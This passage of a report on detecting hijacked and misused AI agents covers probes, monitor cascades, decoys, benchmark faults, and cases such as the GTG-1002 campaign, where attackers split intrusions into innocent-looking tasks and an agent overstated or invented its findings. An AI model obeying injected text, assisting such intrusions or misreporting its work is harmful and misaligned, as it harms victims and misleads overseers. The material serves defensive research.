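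Another problem is that TrajAD checks the trace at a fixed interval. If it finds an error, the agent can go back to the preceding step and try again. With an interval of four steps, TrajAD would check the invoice session after steps 4 and 8, but the agent emails the list outside the company at step 7. Going back can't recall an email, so a monitor has to check the `send_mail` call before it runs.

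### Activation probes

Activation probes, which Ye and colleagues used to study role labels, can also serve as detectors. They read activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for every token. Probes need little extra computation because the agent's model produces the activations anyway. However, most commercial services don't give customers access to activations, so probes mainly suit companies that run an open-weight model themselves.

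A probe can easily learn to recognise the wrong thing. Gupta and Tembey found that a detector may be good at spotting injections that an agent ignores but poor at spotting those it follows. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) uses "exposure" to mean the presence of planted text in what the agent has read, and "commitment" to mean the unsafe tool call the agent may then make.

Sinha tested this on 280 AgentDojo cases with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In 40 cases there was no attack. In another 99, the model read an attack but did not make the unsafe call, and in the remaining 141 it read the attack and made the call. The obvious way to train a probe, contrasting the 141 unsafe cases with all the others, rewards it for recognising only that the model has read an attack. Such a probe would classify 181 of the 280 cases correctly, the 141 unsafe ones and the 40 with no attack,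 and exposure to an attack is easy to detect from the activations.

The resulting probe flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model had read an attack without making the unsafe call, and 18 of the 40 clean cases. Its AUROC was 1.000 for telling exposed cases from clean ones, but only 0.672 for predicting which exposed cases would end in an unsafe call.

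Sinha then retrained the probe on only the 240 exposed cases, so recognising exposure could no longer help. The same type of probe improved to 0.763, and a more capable type reached 0.853. Retraining on exposed cases also worked on Mistral-7B (0.896) and OLMo-2-7B (0.912), although all three tests used AgentDojo. This suggests that the information needed to predict an unsafe call was already present, but the original training contrast had hidden it.

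The activations weren't essential for this prediction, however. A simple classifier using the words and word pairs in the text visible to the agent scored 0.855. When Sinha tested both methods on user tasks that weren't in their training data, the probe's score fell to 0.795 and the text classifier's to 0.780. Qwen identified attacks almost perfectly, but it was much worse at forecasting whether it would obey them, scoring only 0.615. Written explanations derived from its activations also lost most of the signal.

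Both kinds of alert can be useful if the analyst knows which one has arrived. An exposure alert at step 4 would indicate that Halden's PDF contains planted text. Staff could quarantine the file and look for other sessions that had read it, even if the assistant had ignored the request. A commitment alert would be a reason to stop the assistant immediately. A vendor that reports only how well its probe separates attacked sessions from clean ones has shown only that the probe detects exposure.

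Companies have far more harmless sessions than attacked ones, so they may want to train probes on harmless data alone. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tried this with three open-weight models. They trained probes on harmless AgentDojo runs to predict incorrect tool calls, such as calls to the wrong tool or with the wrong arguments, then tested them under three kinds of attack. An agent can make an incorrect call without obeying an attacker, so predicting these errors is different from detecting a hijack.

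For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.695 on harmless runs, 0.702 under prompt injection and 0.731 under tool poisoning, but it fell to 0.431 under a system-override attack, which is worse than guessing. Token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each token in its tool call, still reached 0.758 under that attack. Only six of the 72 comparisons between probes and simpler measures showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and all six were for this model under the system-override attack. A probe trained on harmless runs can therefore fail under some attacks but not others, and tests on harmless data would not reveal the weakness.

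### Cascades

A cascade saves money and time by putting a cheap filter in front of a costlier judge. The filter examines everything and escalates only doubtful cases. If the escalation rate is the share of calls that go to the judge, then

recall = share of attacks escalated × share of escalated attacks that the judge flags

average delay = filter delay + escalation rate × judge delay.

The judge can't catch an attack that the filter never escalates. The filter should therefore favour high recall, even if it raises many false alarms, because the judge can dismiss most of them.

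In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade of a filter and a judge on 10,007 shell commands from simulated software work. The filter is a 66-million-parameter classifier that rates each command as safe, warning or critical. The judge is a general language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warranted the command.

| Configuration | Detection | False-positive rate | Escalation rate | Average delay |
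|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0% | 4 ms |
| Critical commands go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Warning and critical commands go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Critical commands go to gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Critical commands go to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

Every malicious command in this test was the same credential upload, placed in different conversations. The cascade caught that upload consistently, but the test didn't measure how it would handle other attacks. The false-positive rates are more informative because the harmless commands were varied. Escalating warnings as well as critical alerts only added false alarms, since the classifier had already rated every attack as critical. A weak judge can also dismiss correct alerts, as the smallest one did with two attacks that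 the classifier had flagged.

The delay varied widely between commands. The figures imply that each escalated command took about 1.2 seconds with the recommended judge, Qwen3.5-2B, while the rest took 4 milliseconds. They also imply that about a third of the commands were malicious, far more than a company would normally see. If attacks were rare, the escalation rate should fall to about 16%, the classifier's false-positive rate, and the average delay to about 200 milliseconds.

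Zhang and colleagues used rules as the filter. Some rules match a single action, while others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. In the invoice session, a sequence rule would escalate the email at step 7, and the judge would read the preceding trace before the email could be sent. A language model revised the rules and the judge's instructions over five rounds, based on mistakes in training runs. The researchers tested the result on 149 recorded workplace runs, 81 of them unsafe.

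| Configuration | Detection | False-positive rate | Judge calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Cascade before revision | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Cascade after revision | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised cascade needed 71% fewer judge calls and halved the false-positive rate, but it detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. The judge caught ten unsafe runs only when it examined every action. The cascade missed five of these because its rules didn't escalate the action that mattered, and the other five because the judge examined that action but gave too mild a verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured tokens but not delay, so their results don't show how long an agent would have to wait.

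In 14 of the cascade's 59 detections, the judge's provider refused to process the request, apparently because the trace contained harmful material, and the researchers counted the refusal as an alert. Without those refusals, they can guarantee a detection rate of only 55.6%. Treating refusals as alerts is sensible, since otherwise some of the most harmful traces would go unexamined, but a different judge may not refuse the same requests.

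### When each detector is worth its cost

For the office assistant, an injection classifier is worth running on every email and PDF if it rarely flags the company's own harmless files. The company can check this by replaying past sessions, without collecting any attacks. If the classifier would interrupt 6% of jobs when only 0.2% of sessions are hijacks, it could send suspicious text to a judge instead of stopping the job.

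A language-model monitor is most useful just before an action that is hard to reverse. The harmless invoice session has three such calls (two payments and an email). A delay of a second or two before each would hardly matter, but the same delay before every file read would add up in a long session.

A fine-tuned verifier makes sense if analysts spend a lot of time looking for errors in long traces and the company has many labelled examples. TrajAD kept improving until it had about 50,000 training traces, so this approach may suit a vendor with many customers better than a company with one invoice assistant. An activation probe costs little for a company that already runs its own model, but it should first check whether a simple text classifier does as well on the same sessions.

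A cascade is worthwhile when an agent does a lot of mostly routine work. At the token counts that Zhang and colleagues measured, having the judge examine every action in 10,000 sessions would use 478 million tokens a month, compared with 146 million for the cascade. If the detection rates also carried over, the cascade would miss about two more of the invented company's 20 monthly hijacks than the judge alone. The company could reduce that loss by having the judge directly examine every email to a new outside address and using the filter for everything else.

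## Detecting users who direct agents to attack others

In operator misuse, a monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds no mismatch. A user might ask a coding agent to list the services on a network, look for outdated software and test whether a password works. A security tester with the network owner's permission might make the same requests, and the agent's trace could look identical.

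To tell them apart, a detector needs evidence about the purpose of the work, its targets and the user's other sessions and accounts. The model provider can see some of this evidence and the victim can see a different part, but neither usually sees all of it.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

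The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and the operators lied about the purpose of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says that the sustained activity eventually triggered the detection. It doesn't say which detector raised the alert or how long the campaign had been running by then.

Human operators chose the targets. The agent then mapped their networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example of a database theft, the agent worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for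 example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems for detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

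Outside researchers objected to how little of this they could check. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Without these traces, other organisations couldn't find out whether the same group had attacked them. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the techniques were all off-the-shelf.

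The missing indicators are the more serious problem. Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on common tools, and claims only that an agent combined them in a new way. But its best-known figure, that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, is hard to assess. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't explain how it counted the work. A peak of several requests a second shows that nobody was typing each one, but ordinary scanning software can work that fast. Anthropic had its own records of what the agent did, so it may well be right, but outsiders can't check the percentage.

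### What a provider can see and do

A provider can run classifiers on each request and each action the agent takes, which is enough to block work that is almost never legitimate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block requests for activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. For Gemini, Google says it uses classifiers and protections inside the model, and disables malicious accounts.

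For requests that could be innocent, the provider can combine the evidence from an account's whole history. If the requests are independent, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

odds after *n* requests = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ,

where each *r* is how many times more common that request is among attackers than among other users. As an invented example, ten requests that are each twice as common among attackers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, the chance rises from 0.001% to about 1%, which could justify a closer look but not a ban.

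This calculation is too optimistic for security work, because anyone who tests a network is likely to make all ten requests. When attackers are compared with honest testers rather than with all users, each *r* is close to 1, and multiplying ten of them adds almost no evidence. The provider therefore needs evidence of behaviour that differs between attackers and testers. GTG-1002 attacked many unrelated organisations at once and sorted their data by intelligence value, which a tester would rarely have reason to do.

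Anthropic also gives accounts a risk score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues explain that it adds ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition because, with multiplication, a single zero rating would make the whole score zero, and an account that had developed working malware but had no known victim would be overlooked.

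They applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). A better sign was lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some of that gap may exist because the score already takes the requested harm into account. The study also included only banned accounts, so it can't show how many honest users a detector based on these signs would flag.

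Account histories are less useful when one person uses several accounts, but investigators can sometimes connect accounts and operations through shared infrastructure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes about 70 news websites that appeared independent. Investigators used the sites' shared hosting to trace them all to a single Claude account, which belonged to a French advertising agency selling political influence. In another case, the first lead came from outside researchers studying a Russian propaganda network. Automated detectors are therefore only one source of leads, and people still have to decide whether the connections are real.

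Even a careful investigation covers only one company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and attackers may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. Each provider might then see only a few harmless-looking tasks. Providers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find, as Anthropic says it did with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

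### Attacks that providers reported in 2026

Anthropic's September report describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of the cyber cases.

| Case | Who was responsible, according to Anthropic | Scale | Problem for detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Agents rebuilt the group's malware when security products recognised it |
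| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | One breach exposed data from about 200 customers of a software provider | Attackers used a victim's AI account for about three weeks |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Some of the work resembled ordinary vulnerability research |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | The attacker switched to AI accounts stolen from a victim |
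| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | The campaign ran for a month on stolen AI accounts |

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. But they are easier to check than GTG-1002 because the report lists indicators, such as internet addresses, for several of them. Microsoft had also published its own account of one of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026.

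In three of the five cases, the attackers used stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a provider's models and bill the account owner. This weakens account-level detection because the attacker's requests are mixed with the customer's and all appear to come from the customer. A sudden change in the account's activity may still stand out. But suspending the key also interrupts the customer's own software, and the attacker may have other stolen keys. The provider has to block the key and help the customer replace it.

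### What a victim can see

The victim of an attack can't see the attacker's requests to the model and has to rely on the records of its own systems, where the first sign may be speed. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent found a leaked credential in public code on GitHub and used it to sign in to an organisation's cloud account. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that the agent was copying data from the organisation's store of passwords and keys five minutes after it started searching. One batch of requests failed because it used the wrong version of an interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that the five-minute figure comes from a single case, not an average.

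Speed alone doesn't prove that an AI agent is responsible. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an attacker who used an ordinary script to steal 53 fake credentials over six days and try them within ten seconds of each theft. The difference matters to defenders because a script usually stops when its method fails, whereas an agent may try something else.

The pattern of requests is better evidence. Many recent attacks used ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have misused it. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft found that the framework adds no new attack techniques, and considers a burst of varied, unusual requests from one source the strongest sign. Looking for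 such bursts is also a suitable way to detect attackers like GTG-20006, whose agents could change a file faster than defenders could write a new signature for it. A legitimate penetration test would produce similar bursts, so the company needs to keep track of the tests it has ordered.

Some repetition is visible only in records from more than one victim. GTG-50020 found one attack that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against all 30 AI companies. Each company might have seen an isolated incident, but a cloud provider or a group of companies that shared their records could have recognised the campaign.

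### Decoys

A decoy is a fake server, file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any contact with it is suspicious. The company in the invoice example could put a fake customer list and a fake cloud password in its file store. Decoys don't require a profile of normal behaviour or a list of known attacks, and they can catch an outsider's agent, a hijacked assistant or a dishonest employee.

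Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs tens of thousands of decoys in a network called MadPot. One imitated a server that offers tools to AI agents, including a tool for obtaining cloud credentials. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that a visitor asked for the list of tools and used the credential tool correctly within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tested the fake credentials within ten seconds and went on to take 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed its approach.

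AWS concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have matched the speed but couldn't have used tools it wasn't written for. This argument is much stronger than one based on speed alone, although it doesn't rule out a person who supervised the agent and occasionally redirected it.

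Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports on 59 runs of ARTEX in an AWS environment that contained canaries, decoys that raise an alert when someone touches them. Every run touched at least one canary, most runs within five minutes. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 95%, which is still high. But the test covered only one framework, and Tracebit, which sells decoys, designed it. A real network might have fewer decoys in less obvious places. Five minutes may also be too slow, since the agent in Microsoft's case was already copying data by then.

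What triggers the alert affects both recall and false alarms. Help Net Security's article, sponsored by a security vendor, describes an experiment in which GitGuardian researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository. In every run where the ARTEX agent investigated, it found eight of them, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. Its model refused to use them, so an alert on the use of a fake credential would have missed all of these runs, while an alert on reading the file would have caught them. But an alert on reading would also go off if the office assistant opened the fake customer list during a harmless search.

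Decoys can also reveal an attacker's plans. In October and November 2026, attacking agents sent requests to Amazon decoys that imitated AI model services. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the requests contained the agents' working memory, including their instructions and hundreds of targets. Amazon used these records to warn customers, but stressed that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target listed. That caution is sensible because GTG-1002's agent often overstated its success.

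### The cost to legitimate security work

Penetration testers, vulnerability researchers and malware analysts need help with tasks that resemble attacks. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate detector can interrupt more honest researchers than criminals. These interruptions can do harm, for example if a researcher can't finish testing a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

Providers mainly respond by verifying defenders and giving them wider access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders keep using its models for riskier work that attackers also do. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a similar-sounding initiative, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, dated 3 September 2026. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model released that day, that it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

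Verifying users is fairer than refusing everyone, but a person's identity and profession are weak evidence of good intentions. One of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Anthropic says that some groups try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes, so providers still need to monitor verified accounts.

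Verification may also favour large security firms, which have contracts and staff to handle the paperwork, over students and volunteers who find flaws in their spare time. A provider could help these smaller testers by accepting other evidence, such as a company's published rules for outside researchers. Checking which targets a tester has permission to attack, as well as who the tester is, would also help. If a tester had permission to work on Halden's network, the provider could allow attack-like requests there and raise an alert when the agent targeted another company's systems.

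## Testing a detector before relying on its alerts

Before a company sends a detector's alerts to its analysts, it needs to know how many there will be and how many will be real. Published results rarely show this, because most tests contain a far larger share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Some tests also contain accidental clues or scoring mistakes that make their results misleading.

### How the attack rate changes precision

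Suppose a company runs *N* sessions, of which a share *π* are attacks, and its detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. There are *πN* attacks, so the detector raises *rπN* real alerts. There are (1 − *π*)*N* harmless sessions, so it also raises *f*(1 − *π*)*N* false ones. Precision is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

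At the invented company, with 20 hijacks in 10,000 sessions, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 15%, as before. In the table, recall stays at 90% while the hijack rate and the false-positive rate vary.

| False-positive rate | Precision if 0.2% of sessions are attacks | Precision if 2% are attacks | Precision if 50% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 15.5% | 90.0% |
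| 1% | 15.3% | 64.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 64.3% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 10% looks good in a test where half the sessions are attacks, because nine in ten of its alerts are real. At the invented company, where attacks are much rarer, fewer than one in fifty of its alerts would be real.

The formula applies Bayes' theorem, and ignoring *π* is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick ones.

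He then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught both, only two-thirds of its alerts would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and its precision would be about 2%. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its recall does. The table shows the difference at an attack rate of 0.2%, where cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% multiplies precision by more than eight, while doubling recall could at most double it.

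It is less certain how many false alarms analysts will tolerate. A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security. He turned to research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

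### A worked case with agent traces

Abbasi and colleagues measured how this problem affects detectors that read agents' traces. They first audited eleven published evaluations, including those of Praetor, TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Skynet and TrajAD. In tests that mixed harmful and harmless traces, between 16% and 86% of the traces were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, six did not test on data from a second source, and only Praetor's included attackers who adapted to the detector. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

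They then ran their own tests, mostly on *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic traces generated with a language model. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. They include 5,536 successful hijacks, 4,000 ordinary harmless traces, 1,500 hard negatives, and 1,500 failed attacks in which the agent read planted text but refused to follow it.

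One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained combines the number of times the agent used each tool with ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacks in the training data and did not adjust it afterwards. On new traces, it caught 77.1% of the hijacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the benign traces.

If 2% of sessions are attacks, 1,000 sessions contain 20 attacks and 980 harmless sessions. The detector catches about 15 of the attacks and raises 188 false alarms, for a total of 203 alerts and a precision of 0.076. At an assumed ten minutes an alert, an analyst would need 34 hours to review them all, and five attacks would still go unnoticed. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to

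*rπ* / (1 − *π*) = 0.771 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 1.6%,

about a twelfth of the measured rate. The 2% is itself only an assumption, since nobody knows how many agent sessions attackers hijack. At 0.1%, only one alert in 250 would be real.

The next table compares this detector with four others at a 2% attack rate. AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare.

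| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| Words in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 100% |

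The word-based detector's result is misleading, for reasons that become clear on a second test set.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector sees. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. The 7.6% in the table assumes that hard negatives make up 27% of harmless sessions, as in the test. Leaving them out of the test would raise the reported precision from 7.6% to 11.7% with no change to the detector.

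AgentDrift's hard negatives may still be too easy for the invoice assistant. They contain suspicious phrases, such as a request to forward a report to an audit address, but that address belongs to the user's company. Only 9.9% include an outside recipient. AgentDrift therefore has few examples like a legitimate request to mail the customer list to an external auditor, which is probably the assistant's hardest case.

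### Unfamiliar tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in a test that use a tool from the detector's training data. If the invoice assistant makes six calls and one uses a tool that wasn't in that data, coverage is 5/6, or 83%.

Abbasi and colleagues lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time. When every tool was familiar, the detector that uses the order of tools scored highest at 0.936, followed by the detector that combines tool counts with behaviour at 0.879 and the behaviour-only detector at 0.830. The ranking began to reverse near 50% coverage. With no familiar tools, the order-based detector fell to 0.674 and the combined detector to 0.787, while the behaviour-only detector stayed at 0.830 because it never used tool names. A company that chose the detector that scored best on a standard test could therefore end up with the worst of the three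 after replacing its tools.

The order-based detector's false-positive rate also rose, from 4.5% to 73.7%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, the higher rate produces about 720 false alarms per 1,000 sessions.

The cause was mostly an input that training had never covered. The order-based detector replaces each unfamiliar tool with a placeholder, but the training traces contained no unfamiliar tools, so it never learned what the placeholder should mean. In the combined detector, a session with no familiar tools has a count of zero for every tool. With the weights learned in training, those zeros always shift the result towards "attack" by the same amount, whatever the agent did.

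A simple remedy is to hide some tool names during training, so the detector learns to work without them. When a random 20% of the names were hidden, the order-based detector did slightly better on familiar tools (0.943) and much better on unfamiliar ones (0.794). Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

Old thresholds can still fail after this remedy. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that reads the text of each step and has no such untrained input. When they withheld one of the five subject areas from training, its false-positive rate in that area rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, and in banking its recall fell to 34.5%.

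The reversal may be less severe elsewhere. AgentDrift is an extreme case because no two of its areas share a tool. A similar test on recorded runs from AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behaviour-only detectors.

### Why near-perfect detectors failed on a second test set

AgentDojo provides a different kind of evidence because real language models carried out its tasks. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 recorded runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 harmless runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%.

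The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. At its old threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones. The word-based detector flagged no runs. The same types of detector reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's hijacks were detectable, but what the detectors had learned from AgentDrift did not apply to them.

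The detectors had learned, in large part, to recognize how AgentDrift's traces were written. One model generated all the traces, using separate instructions and a single worked example for each category, and each category ended up with its own recurring wording. More than a quarter of the planted texts name the same fictitious internet domain, and three-quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training traces but in under 5% of hijacked ones and in no hard negatives. A detector can use such clues to tell the categories apart without learning anything about hijacks.

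Pinjari and Saint-Germain themselves found that users' identities are another clue, because in four of the five subject areas most of the invented users appear in only one category. A program that only looked up each user's category was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always guessing that no hijack had occurred. They recommend hiding the users' identities. But Abbasi and colleagues found that masking names or removing digits changed the AUROC of the word-based detector by no more than 0.001, because the remaining clues were spread across many words.

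Pinjari and Saint-Germain had also tested a simple classifier that used six surface features, such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients. It caught only 55.4% of attacks, and they concluded that keyword shortcuts could not solve AgentDrift. The later word-based result shows that this conclusion was too optimistic, because a classifier can fail with six poor features and still succeed with thousands of better ones.

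AgentDojo has an even simpler clue, five fixed attack phrases that appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that looks only for those phrases reaches an AUROC of 0.998, but it also flags 94.7% of the runs in which the agent resisted the attack.

AlignmentCheck, which judges the agent's actions, did much better without training on either test set, and its AUROC was almost the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934) as with Llama 3.3 (0.930). In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also found that monitors judging actions did better, scoring 0.99 on injection attacks, compared with 0.52 for those judging the content of the conversation. The harmless traces in that test also contained planted text, which the agent had refused to follow, so a monitor could not identify a hijack from the presence of planted text alone.

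AlignmentCheck's precision was still low at a 2% attack rate, although it varied more with the choice of model. With Llama 3.3, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, so its precision was 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, which raised precision to 32.0%, but there were so few harmless runs that the true precision could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the same monitor flagged 31.3% of harmless traces, and its precision was 5.4%. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be better than they would be elsewhere.

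These findings are a good reason to distrust results from a single test set, but they don't show how a particular commercial detector would perform. Abbasi and colleagues mostly tested simple detectors of their own and tried transfer in only one direction, from synthetic traces to recorded ones. The two sets differ in their tools, tasks, attack wording and definition of a successful attack, so we can't tell which difference caused the failure. The detectors also scored finished sessions, which is easier than deciding whether to stop an agent halfway through. No attacker in the tests adapted to the detectors, and attackers control some of the features the detectors relied on, so recall could be much lower against an attacker who does adapt.

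### Mistakes in the test itself

A test can also go wrong before anyone runs a detector. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an unnamed prompt injection benchmark and found that its scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments. Under that rule, the harmless invoice session would count as a theft, because the assistant uses `send_mail` to send its user a summary.

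Shaw applied this rule and a stricter one to the same 258 recorded attack runs. The attack success rate was 21.7% (56 runs) under the loose rule and 1.2% (3 runs) under the stricter one, which also required the arguments to match the attacker's goal. So 53 of the 56 supposed successes were false. A perfect detector that flagged only the three real hijacks would appear to have a recall of about 5% if it were tested against the loose labels.

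Shaw found three other faults:

- The benchmark never delivered 39 of its 43 planted texts to the agent, but still counted each run as an attack.
- It blamed the defence for tasks that failed because a file was missing or the model could not use tools. Counting only failures that the defence could have caused reduced the rate of wrongly rejected tasks from 10.3% to 6.7%.
- It saved only percentages, so nobody could check individual runs.

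Correcting the benchmark changed its conclusions about some models. The original version reported a 62.8% attack success rate against the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never obeyed it. With only 43 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 8%, and the attacks were not adapted to the model, so this result doesn't prove the model is safe. Shaw's paper is a single-author preprint about one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common these faults are. But they are easy to check for, and Shaw's software will not start a test if the planted text has no valid location or the attacker's goal is impossible to achieve.

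Labels also need checking. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that generated AgentDrift review its traces, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives (harmless traces that resemble attacks), mostly because they looked suspicious. But people who read a sample of 1,200 traces found that 99.6% were labeled correctly. A company that used only a language model to label its test sessions might therefore label its most important harmless cases as attacks.

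### A test protocol

The company should start by running a few attacks and harmless tasks by hand. For each attack, someone should confirm that the planted text reached the assistant and that the label depends on what the assistant did, such as mailing the list to the outside address. The company should save every trace so it can correct scoring mistakes without repeating the runs.

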